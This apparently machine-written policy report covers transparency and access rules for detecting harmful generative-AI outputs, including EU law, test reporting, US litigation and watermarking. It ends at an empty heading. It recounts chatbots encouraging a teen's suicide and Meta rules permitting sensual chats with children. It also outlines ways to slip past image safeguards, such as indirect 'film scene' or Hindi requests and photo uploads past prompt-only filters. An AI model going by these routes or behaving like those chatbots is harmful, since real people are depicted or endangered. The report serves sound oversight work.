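# Transparency and Access Requirements for Detecting Harmful Outputs of Generative AI

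## What it means to detect a harmful output

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a typed or spoken request. Examples include OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, image generators and voice-cloning tools. Most outputs are harmless, but some are sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, false medical advice, or messages that encourage someone to hurt themselves. People outside the company that runs a system can find these harmful outputs only with information, tools and access that the company controls. Which of these a law should require depends on what "detecting" a harmful output means, and people use the word for several different tasks.

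The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides responsibility between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a newspaper does when it publishes AI-written articles. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that a company also becomes a provider if it modifies another firm's system and releases the result under its own name. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only carries content made by others. The Act's transparency duties for content that private users make and platforms spread therefore fall mostly on the provider.

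The guidelines count as output both content that a system generates from a prompt and existing content that it alters. Material that mixes human and AI work also counts, which matters for fake intimate images because they often start from a real photograph.

### Three senses of "harmful"

An output can injure someone, break the law, or breach a content rule, which is a standard a company sets for its own product. Often it does all three, but Meta's internal rules for its chatbots show that the three can differ widely. In August 2025, Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carried the findings of a Reuters review of the document, which runs to more than 200 pages. The rules let the chatbot write an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia, a claim the document called "verifiably false", if the article included a disclaimer.

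Such an article complies with the content rule but can still harm the person it names, for instance when someone copies the text without the disclaimer. Whether it is illegal depends on a country's defamation law and how that law treats a company whose own software wrote the words. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that "legally we don't have the answers yet".

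An output can also violate these rules without injuring anyone or breaking the law. They forbid definitive healthcare advice in language such as "I recommend", so a chatbot would seem to breach them if it answered a description of a heart attack with "I recommend that you call an ambulance".

Content rules also change. After Reuters asked about passages in Meta's rules that allowed romantic talk with children, Meta removed the passages, and conversations the rules had allowed became violations. A company's count of "violating outputs" therefore means little unless the company states which version of its rules it applied.

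### Four tasks under one name

*Origin detection* is finding out whether AI made or altered a piece of content, and which system did it. Software can check for a machine-readable mark, which EU law now requires providers to add. The mark may be signed metadata (information attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering) or a watermark (an imperceptible statistical pattern in the content itself). If there is no mark, forensic detection looks for features typical of AI-made content, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that such techniques have only a limited success rate. Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the watermark on all of the company's AI-generated images, notes that a detector can correctly identify a picture as AI-made without establishing where it came from.

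*Harm classification* means deciding whether content is harmful under a stated definition. *Behaviour testing* means systematically prompting a model to learn when and how often it produces harmful outputs. *Prevalence measurement* means estimating how many harmful outputs a system produces in real use.

Each task needs different materials. Origin detection needs the item and, if the item carries a mark, software that can read it. Classification needs the item, its context and a definition. Behaviour testing needs the model, and prevalence measurement needs a sample of real traffic or of what users have published. A provider can therefore supply everything needed for one task without making the other three possible.

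Policy language makes it harder to define detection. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of terminology in policy documents, found that "watermarking" sometimes means only invisible marks and sometimes any means of tracing content. In the European Commission's guidelines, a "detection tool" is one that detects whether AI generated or manipulated the content. A provider can therefore meet its legal duty of "detection" with a tool that does not assess whether the content is harmful.

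### A fake intimate image

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself on a social network. A detection tool reads the picture's watermark and identifies the generator. She can now prove that it is fake, but the watermark does not identify the person who made the picture. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about who created the content for the purpose of marking it.

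Proving that an output is AI-generated also leaves much of the harm in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of fake intimate images, where damage to reputation and relationships may persist after everyone knows the content is fake, because people often keep their first emotional response.

Experimental evidence supports this. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe and asked whether he was guilty, on a scale from −3 to +3. In their second experiment, with 275 participants, those who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14. Those who first read that the video was a deepfake averaged 0.62. A control group, for whom background noise drowned out the confession, averaged −0.29. The warning removed most of the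 video's effect, but more than a third remained. Across the three experiments, most participants relied on the content despite a specific warning, even among those who said they believed the warning. Because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as part of the story, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule out.

Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a survey in which researchers at the German security institute CISPA and two partner institutions asked more than 1,300 participants to judge imitation news posts. AI labels reduced belief in false posts with AI-made images, but they also made participants more likely to believe unlabelled false posts and to doubt labelled true ones. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects on similar grounds to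 treating "AI-generated" as a synonym for disinformation.

Software can detect nudity in the woman's picture, but whether the picture is harmful also depends on whether she is a real person and whether she agreed to it, which the pixels don't show. A company can write the answer into its rules for a celebrity. Meta's rules required its chatbot to refuse outright requests for Taylor Swift "completely naked", but if the picture shows a private person, someone has to ask her whether she agreed.

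The law also separates the origin of content from its legality. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the woman can notify the platform that the picture is illegal. Point 96 of the Commission's guidelines states that a mark or label "should not influence the assessment and the decision on the illegality" of content. In the guidelines' example, someone reports a labelled deepfake as possible child sexual abuse material, and the platform must judge the image solely under the applicable law, such as criminal law. The rule also protects lawful content, since a mark on a piece of satire is not evidence that it is illegal. Where a law depends on whether viewers were deceived, a visible notice could presumably still be relevant. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, they differ sharply from Meta's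 rule on the royal article, under which the disclaimer determined the outcome.

Behaviour testing would mean asking the generator for sexual images of consenting volunteers, in many wordings, and counting how often it complies. If the generator refuses 98 requests in 100, we still can't tell whether it made the woman's picture or how many such pictures exist. A 2% failure rate yields 20,000 images if users make a million similar requests, but only one if they make fifty.

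Only prevalence measurement can show the total number of harmful outputs. Outsiders wanted that figure in January 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making large numbers of sexualised images of real people. A total can help persuade a regulator to act against a company, but it does not resolve a complaint about a single image.

### A harmful chatbot conversation

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had spent months talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The complaint, as described in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that whether the law can hold the company responsible was still before a San Francisco court. The claim is therefore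 based on an injury, although it is still undecided whether anything illegal occurred.

Origin detection contributes almost nothing here. Adam knew he was talking to ChatGPT, and the chat logs record it.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but this did not help, and the conversation continued. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. The last photograph Adam sent, which the complaint treats as an unmistakable sign of danger, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A flag on a message about self-harm may also indicate a user in distress rather than a harmful reply, and a tool that detects distress does not necessarily detect harmful replies.

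OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's classifier sometimes underestimates the severity of content and lets through what it should have blocked. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

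Behaviour testing can miss such a case when the tests do not resemble how people use the model. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI had evaluated the model almost entirely with isolated, one-off prompts, although people talk to it at length. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and by October 2025 it had added long conversations to its tests. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grading rated the new GPT-5 model compliant with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the 91% does not mean that 9% of real replies about suicide are bad.

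The same announcement also gives figures for real use. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures measure how often users appear to be at risk, though newspapers could easily mistake them for rates of harmful output. OpenAI also reported that the rate of non-compliant replies had fallen by 65%, but it did not give the starting rate, so a reader cannot work out how many remained.

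### Error rates when harm is rare

Classification and prevalence measurement both rely on automated detectors, and three quantities describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The same definitions apply to origin detection, with "AI-made" in place of "harmful".

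Take 1,000,000 items of which 1,000 are harmful, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 10,940, or 8.7%. More than nine flags in ten are wrong, from a detector that most people would call accurate. The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of harmful items in the whole: 1% of a very large innocent group outnumbers 95% of a small harmful one. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *p*:

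precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

On a test set that is half harmful and half innocent, the same detector reaches a precision of 99%. That figure is correct, but a provider that publishes it tells a regulator almost nothing about how the detector performs in use. If one item in a thousand is harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, roughly a tenth of what it was, for even half the flags to be correct. OpenAI compares its own difficulty to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05% of messages, the detector in the table would be right in fewer than 5% of its flags.

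An analyst who only counted flags would report 10,940 harmful items when there are 1,000. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of items flagged, then dividing the result by recall minus the false positive rate. This gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true prevalence. But a small error in the assumed false positive rate can make the estimate useless. If the real rate is 0.9% and the analyst believes it is 1%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Outsiders who want to check a provider's prevalence estimate therefore need both its counts and its error rates, with the error rates measured on material like the real traffic.

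### Transparency, access and accessibility

Transparency means a provider discloses information. Access means outsiders can examine a model, a detector or a set of records themselves. Accessibility means people, including those with disabilities, can in practice use what they receive. OpenAI's 91% score is an example of transparency without access, since the company describes its mental health evaluations as internal and outsiders cannot rerun them. A detection website that is open to everyone provides access, but it is not accessible if it does not work with a blind person's screen reader.

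Disclosure tends to serve people who resemble those who write it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Among the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of users. The policymaker figure is the least reliable because the researchers recruited that group largely through their own contacts. The study also cites earlier research that found that current ways of explaining AI systems create barriers for neurodivergent people.

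Under the European Commission's guidelines, people must be able to notice and understand the information that the Act's transparency rules require. This includes children and people with disabilities where they belong to the foreseeable audience. A notice that appears only in a manual, under layers of menus or in the terms of use does not meet this standard. The relevant article of the Act creates no accessibility requirements of its own, so a detection tool must work with a screen reader only if older EU directives already cover the product.

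People who look for harmful outputs need different things under each heading. Here, "affected groups" means the people whom outputs depict, target or mislead, whether or not they use the system, and the organisations that represent them.

| | Information | Access | Conditions for using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Definitions of harm, test methods, error rates | Models to query at scale, samples of real use | Documented formats, protection from account bans and lawsuits |
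| Regulators | The provider's own measurements and incident records | Power to demand documents and test systems | Technical staff, results they can compare between providers |
| Affected groups | Whether AI made an item, which system, which rule applied | Free detection tools, a way to report and appeal | Plain wording in their own language, support for assistive technology |

Under the AI Act, anyone affected by a suspected breach of these transparency rules has the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The woman with the fake picture can attach it to her complaint, but the provider holds the evidence of how the generator was tested, what it refuses and how often its marks fail.

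## What developers should document and publish

Developers often publish some of this evidence with a new model, in a document that describes the model and gives the results of their safety tests. Companies call this document a model card or a system card, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) calls it a model report. The company largely decides what to include. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI's documentation changed. OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3, but its technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's architecture and the amount of computing power used to train it. For later models, readers have to piece the information together from system cards, launch posts and web pages.

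### What each disclosure makes possible

A tester needs the company's content rules, with their dates, to know what the company would count as a failure. Before Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules, an outsider who saw the company's chatbot hold a romantic conversation with a child could not tell whether a safeguard had failed or the rules allowed it.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can forbid a subject or set a tone, so the same model may refuse a request in one app and comply in another. Researchers who send thousands of test requests usually use a programming interface, where the app's system prompt may be missing. If the company publishes the prompt, researchers can run the same requests with and without it to find out whether a harmful reply comes from the instructions or from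 the model.

Version identifiers link an output to the exact model that produced it. If parents find dangerous advice in a chat from April and complain in June, an investigator needs to know which model answered in April and whether it is still in use. A product name such as "ChatGPT" doesn't identify the model, because the company can change the model and keep the name.

Knowing what data a model was trained on, and how the developer filtered it, helps outsiders decide what to test. If the developer of an image generator states that it removed all pornography before training, outsiders can check whether the model behaves accordingly. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without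 disclosure nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers told the court in July 2026 that undisclosed training data can also conceal illegal material and "benchmark contamination". Contamination occurs when test questions leak into the training data. A contaminated model can pass a published safety test and still fail when someone rewords the questions.

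California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary may not show whether a particular work was used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her drawings. The summary may give her a data source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A woman looking for her own photographs would have the same problem.

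A list of safeguards helps most when it matches each one to the risk it should reduce. A filter may screen the user's request or the finished output, and training can teach the model to refuse. A tester who knows that an image generator screens only the typed request would upload a photograph, type a harmless request, and check the output.

### One model, two test reports

Take an invented image generator, Marlin 2, whose developer has tested whether it will make sexual images of real people from their photographs. Its system card might contain this:

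> We tested Marlin 2 extensively with internal and external experts. It blocks more than 99% of requests for non-consensual sexual imagery, a major improvement on Marlin 1.

A usable report on the same tests would look more like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Marlin 2, build of 14 September 2026, in the public app with its published system prompt |
| What counts as a failure | Any image that shows the person nude or in a sexual pose (rule 4.2 of the content policy of 1 September) |
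| Requests | 1,200, each sent once with a photograph of one of 40 consenting adults |
| Scoring | Two raters for each output, who agreed on 96%, and a third where they disagreed |
| Direct requests in English | 2 failures in 400: 0.5% (95% interval 0.1–1.8%) |
| Direct requests in Hindi | 22 failures in 400: 5.5% (3.7–8.2%) |
| Indirect requests in English, such as a "film scene" that amounts to the same thing | 48 failures in 400: 12% (9.2–15.6%) |
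| The same indirect requests with the output filter off | 130 failures in 400: 32.5% (28.1–37.2%) |
| Examples | 60 requests public; a government AI safety institute holds the rest and confirms the description |

Both reports are true. The developer took the 99% in the short one from the direct English requests, where the model failed only twice.

A researcher can do very little with the short report except quote it. If she finds a request that gets through, the developer can reply that it belongs to the remaining 1%. She can't compare Marlin 2 with a competing model or tell whether Marlin 1 was given the same test.

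With the longer report, she can rerun the 60 public requests after every update and have her own raters check the scoring. She can also try indirect requests in Hindi, which combine the two weak spots and which the developer did not test. She can work out that the output filter stops 82 of 130 failures, or 63%, and that a company running the model without the filter should expect about one indirect request in three to succeed. As with any behaviour test, neither report shows how many such images users have made.

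Sample size matters most when a test finds no failures. If a model has a true failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result. A test with no failures in 50 attempts is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 6%, and a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to claim a rate below 0.1%. That claim covers only requests like those in the test.

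### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned expectations of this kind into a checklist, with a three-page template for developers to fill in. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but much of it applies to any safety test. It requires developers to report the number and type of test items, an example item with the model's response, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the scoring method and a measure of uncertainty. If another AI model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other automated graders.

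Even the longer Marlin report is incomplete by this checklist. STREAM also covers which result would have counted as a sign of danger, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It includes how much time staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. These items matter to a regulator because a developer that sets no threshold beforehand can call almost any failure rate acceptable afterwards.

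The standard also covers changes to public tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its report on the o3 model, used an open-ended version of a public multiple-choice biology benchmark. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can follow it only if the company documents it well.

STREAM normally compares a model's score with human scores on the same task. This makes sense for laboratory knowledge but little sense for fake nudes, so this part needs adapting. Where a human comparison does not fit, the standard lets the developer explain why and offer a different comparison. For Marlin, that could be with the previous version or a rival product on the same requests.

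McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could fully document a test of 1,200 politely worded requests and still learn nothing about requests that use the slang of abusers.

### What companies disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of current practice. A foundation model is roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and the policies around it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two team members scored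 every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score in the index's December 2025 edition, which is still the latest, was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

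Part of the fall in scores since 2024 comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored below average. The nine companies that appear in both editions average about 49 in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral, which lost 37 points, was one of those that stopped submitting reports. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and left them out in 2025, although it was still among the top three.

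For someone looking for harmful outputs, a handful of indicators matter more than the total.

| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| List of the risks considered | 9 |
| List of safeguards added in training | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Measurements of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
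| Risk tests that outsiders can rerun | 1 |
| Safeguard tests that outsiders can rerun | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies tell users what they may not do, but most publish no evidence of what happens when users break these rules. They disclose even less about their training data. Eight of the 13 companies in the index scored zero on the properties of that data, such as its size and languages, and only IBM named the sources it licenses. Midjourney, whose model was the only one in the index that produces images, scored zero on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release. xAI also scored zero on all three, a month before the surge of sexualised Grok images.

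A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every indicator has equal weight, so a company earns as much for disclosing its water use as for publishing its risk tests. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it. That rule may help explain why Writer, which sells to businesses, scored 100% on usage data even though no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model.

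### Who may read what the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to recording at least the information listed in a standard form. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the form's categories, which include the model's version, release date, architecture, intended uses and training process, and the source, volume and curation of its data. The form has no category for safeguards or safety tests.

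Very little of this reaches the public. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, must request its part of the form, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for items it strictly needs. Companies that build the model into their own products can obtain the part meant for them, and the provider should answer their further questions within 14 days. All recipients must keep the information confidential. The provider must publish contact details for such requests and, under a separate duty in the Act, a summary of the training content. The Code only encourages the provider to consider publishing the rest. A start-up building a companion app can therefore learn more about the underlying model than a researcher investigating that app.

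The Act adds duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Companies that signed the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release, covering their risk tests and safeguards. They publish a summary only where necessary. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Seven of the 13 companies in the index signed the whole Code, and xAI signed part of it. Midjourney and Meta did not sign, so they must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

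American states require developers to publish more, but on narrower subjects. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) makes developers of the most advanced models publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce risks, and that New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition does not cover fake nudes or conversations that encourage self-harm.

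| Law | Document | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation | AI Office on request; companies building on the model, in part |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Everyone |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Safety and Security Model Report, under the Code | AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
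| California SB 53 | Safety framework and risk disclosures | Everyone |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Everyone, from January 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Everyone |

Nothing in this table clearly requires Marlin's developer to publish its 12% failure rate. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into confidential channels. Confidential reports can help a regulator that already has a question for a company, but not the researchers, journalists and victims' organisations that often find the problem first.

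### Trade secrets

The main legal test of these duties concerns training data. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

The law requires developers to post only a high-level summary of their training data, covering such things as its general sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. CAIDP, which supports the law, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures under it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as reported in Bloomberg Law's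 *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Companies competing to build the most advanced models may lose something if rivals learn where their data comes from. IBM earned every point on data and computing power and still sells its models, but that is weak evidence against the trade-secret argument, because IBM sells to businesses that want such assurances and does not compete for the most advanced models. The trade-secret argument is much weaker when applied to safety tests. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that Marlin 2 fails more often in Hindi. The developer might lose customers by publishing that failure rate, but those customers need to know it.

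### Compelled speech

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. When a law makes a company publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, and the outcome can depend on which standard the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three:

- *Strict scrutiny* requires a law narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Laws rarely survive it.
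- The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test allows a required disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that get this test survive.

Bernal applied *Central Hudson* and ruled for California at this stage, but cautioned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment argument later in the case. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that the ruling could undo other disclosure laws. At least one free-speech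 group, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law, and it argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that disclosure can break the companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

Earlier rulings by the same appeals court are more relevant to harmful outputs than the training-data dispute. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. It also blocked a requirement for online services to report on the risk that children would see harmful content, because it would have made businesses "opine" on that risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that lawmakers should ask for facts about a product and avoid requiring judgements on contested questions.

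By that reasoning, a duty to publish the number of requests, the scoring rule and the count of failures is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to explain how dangerous the model is. A law would have more difficulty setting the harm categories without imposing the state's view of what is harmful. In the 2024 case the court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose the moderation policies they already have, so a law might instead ask developers to report test results against their own published rules. This would reward lenient rules, though, since a chatbot whose rules allow it to flirt with children would pass. Legislators could limit the problem by adding categories that criminal law already defines, such as sexual images of children, which a court would have little reason to find controversial.

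### Help to attackers

*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material, objects that model cards describing each model's safeguards can help offenders pick a vulnerable model, just as they help careful users pick a well-protected one. It adds that disclosing safeguards achieves little while developers remain free to release models that have none.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement the developer then publishes. This keeps the wording of the requests that worked private, but the failure rate remains visible and could help an offender find a weak model.

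Keeping a failure rate secret offers less protection when the rate is high. At Marlin's 12% failure rate on indirect requests, someone who tried 20 of them would have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88²⁰), if the attempts were independent. Hiding the rate from that person would achieve almost nothing and would leave parents and regulators uninformed. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same 20 attempts would have only a 2% chance of success, and the method behind a rare success is worth protecting. A sensible rule would be to publish failure rates but withhold working methods, delaying publication briefly if the developer can fix the weakness. Delay helps less with models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

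### Cost to small firms

Documentation takes time that a small company may not have, and one company told the index's researchers its team was too busy to write a report. Lawmakers have mostly responded with exemptions. Under the EU Code, the documentation commitments do not apply to qualifying free and open-source models without systemic risk, a company that modifies someone else's model has to document only its modification, and smaller firms may put less detail in their Model Reports.

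Small companies can disclose more than large ones. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, scored 72 and 66 in the index, while Google scored 41 and Amazon 39.

Exemptions based on size make sense for catastrophic risks, which come mainly from the largest and most expensive models. They work badly for sexual images of real people, because a very small firm can modify an open-source image model and sell a service that undresses people in photographs. It would be better to ask every provider that offers a generator to the public for at least the version, the content rules, the safeguards and one results table like Marlin's, and to ask large companies for more.

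### Documents that go out of date

A test report describes a model as it was when tested, but providers keep changing their models after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on what they disclose about these changes and proposes thresholds that would trigger a new disclosure. It treats a low score as a lack of public evidence, not as proof of misconduct. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines the same problem in safety frameworks, where a developer can alter its public commitments without announcing the change. Every company in the Transparency Index publishes a change log, but at least six have no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

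The EU Code requires signatories to update their documentation when relevant facts change and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The archive stays with the company, so outsiders can't use it to find out what changed. Developers would need to update their public reports in the same way, date every version, and keep the old ones online.

The test results also need updating, and lawmakers have to decide how large a change should require a new report. Suppose Marlin's developer repeats the 400 indirect requests after an update and counts 60 failures, up from 48. The failure rate has risen from 12% to 15%, but chance alone could easily produce that difference in samples of this size. A rise to 80 failures, or 20%, would be hard to explain by chance. A rule that required a new report after any rise of three percentage points would therefore cause many false alarms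 unless the developer also ran several times as many requests. An outsider with only the 60 public examples could detect only a very large change, so the institute that holds the full set should rerun it after each major update and publish the number of failures.

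## Marking AI-generated content so that its origin can be checked

Test reports describe how a generator usually behaves, so the woman with the fake nude picture can't use them to find out whether Marlin 2 or a rival product made it. That requires the provider to leave a trace when its system creates the picture. It can attach a record to the file, hide a pattern in the content, or keep a fingerprint of the output on its own servers.

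### Signed metadata

C2PA is an open standard for signed metadata, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. AI companies, camera makers and developers of photo-editing software use it. When a generator finishes an image, its software writes a short record stating, for example, that an AI system created the file and when. The software also computes a hash of the image, a string of characters that would change if a single pixel did, and adds it to the record. Then it signs the record with a secret key, which a certificate links to the provider. Anyone with C2PA software can recompute the hash and check the signature. If both match, neither the image nor the record has changed since the provider signed it.

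The signature proves that the provider vouched for this record about this exact file. It doesn't show who typed the prompt, and it may not show how much the AI contributed. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that when people use Claude, the company's AI model, to convert a file, the result can carry a Claude mark even if the content came from somewhere else.

People often lose signed metadata by accident. Saving a file in another format can strip it, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. Some social networks and messaging apps also remove metadata from uploaded pictures. The woman should therefore download the picture and keep the link, as well as taking a screenshot. If she finds no metadata, she still can't tell whether the picture is AI-generated.

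The privacy risk depends on what the record contains. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary rulebook published in June 2026, encourages providers to record the name of the system, the company and the time. They may add the model's version, which would help an investigator work out which build made an output. Under the code, the record should omit personal information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Even so, a provider that keeps account records could probably use an exact time to identify the person who made the request, which would help the police find a blackmailer but could also expose an anonymous satirist.

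### Watermarks in images, audio and video

A watermark is part of the content itself, so there is no separate record to lose. In a common design, the developer trains two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, and the other learns to recognise them. During training, software crops, compresses and resizes the images between the two, so the networks learn a pattern that survives these changes. For video, the system marks the frames, and for audio it changes the sound in ways too faint to hear. The European Commission's guidelines require marks in both the pictures and the soundtrack of a video, which matters if someone reuses only a cloned voice. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its version, SynthID.

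Marks of this kind can survive a screenshot. Under the code, a provider's marking as a whole should withstand compression, cropping, format changes, and even being printed and scanned or filmed off a screen, as far as technically feasible. But each of these changes can weaken the pattern, and a small or heavily cropped picture holds less of it.

Finding the watermark shows that at least part of the content probably passed through a system that applies that mark, but the scene may still be real. For example, someone might use an AI editor to replace the background of a genuine photograph of an injury. The edited file may then carry a mark, which an abuser could use to dismiss the photograph as fake. People can also try to copy a mark onto content that no AI touched, and under the code, providers should test against this. A platform should therefore never reject a picture as evidence only because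 it carries a mark.

A watermark can also contain a message that viewers can't see. A 32-bit message is enough to give each of more than four billion accounts its own number. Providers choose whether to number accounts this way, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

### Fingerprints and logs

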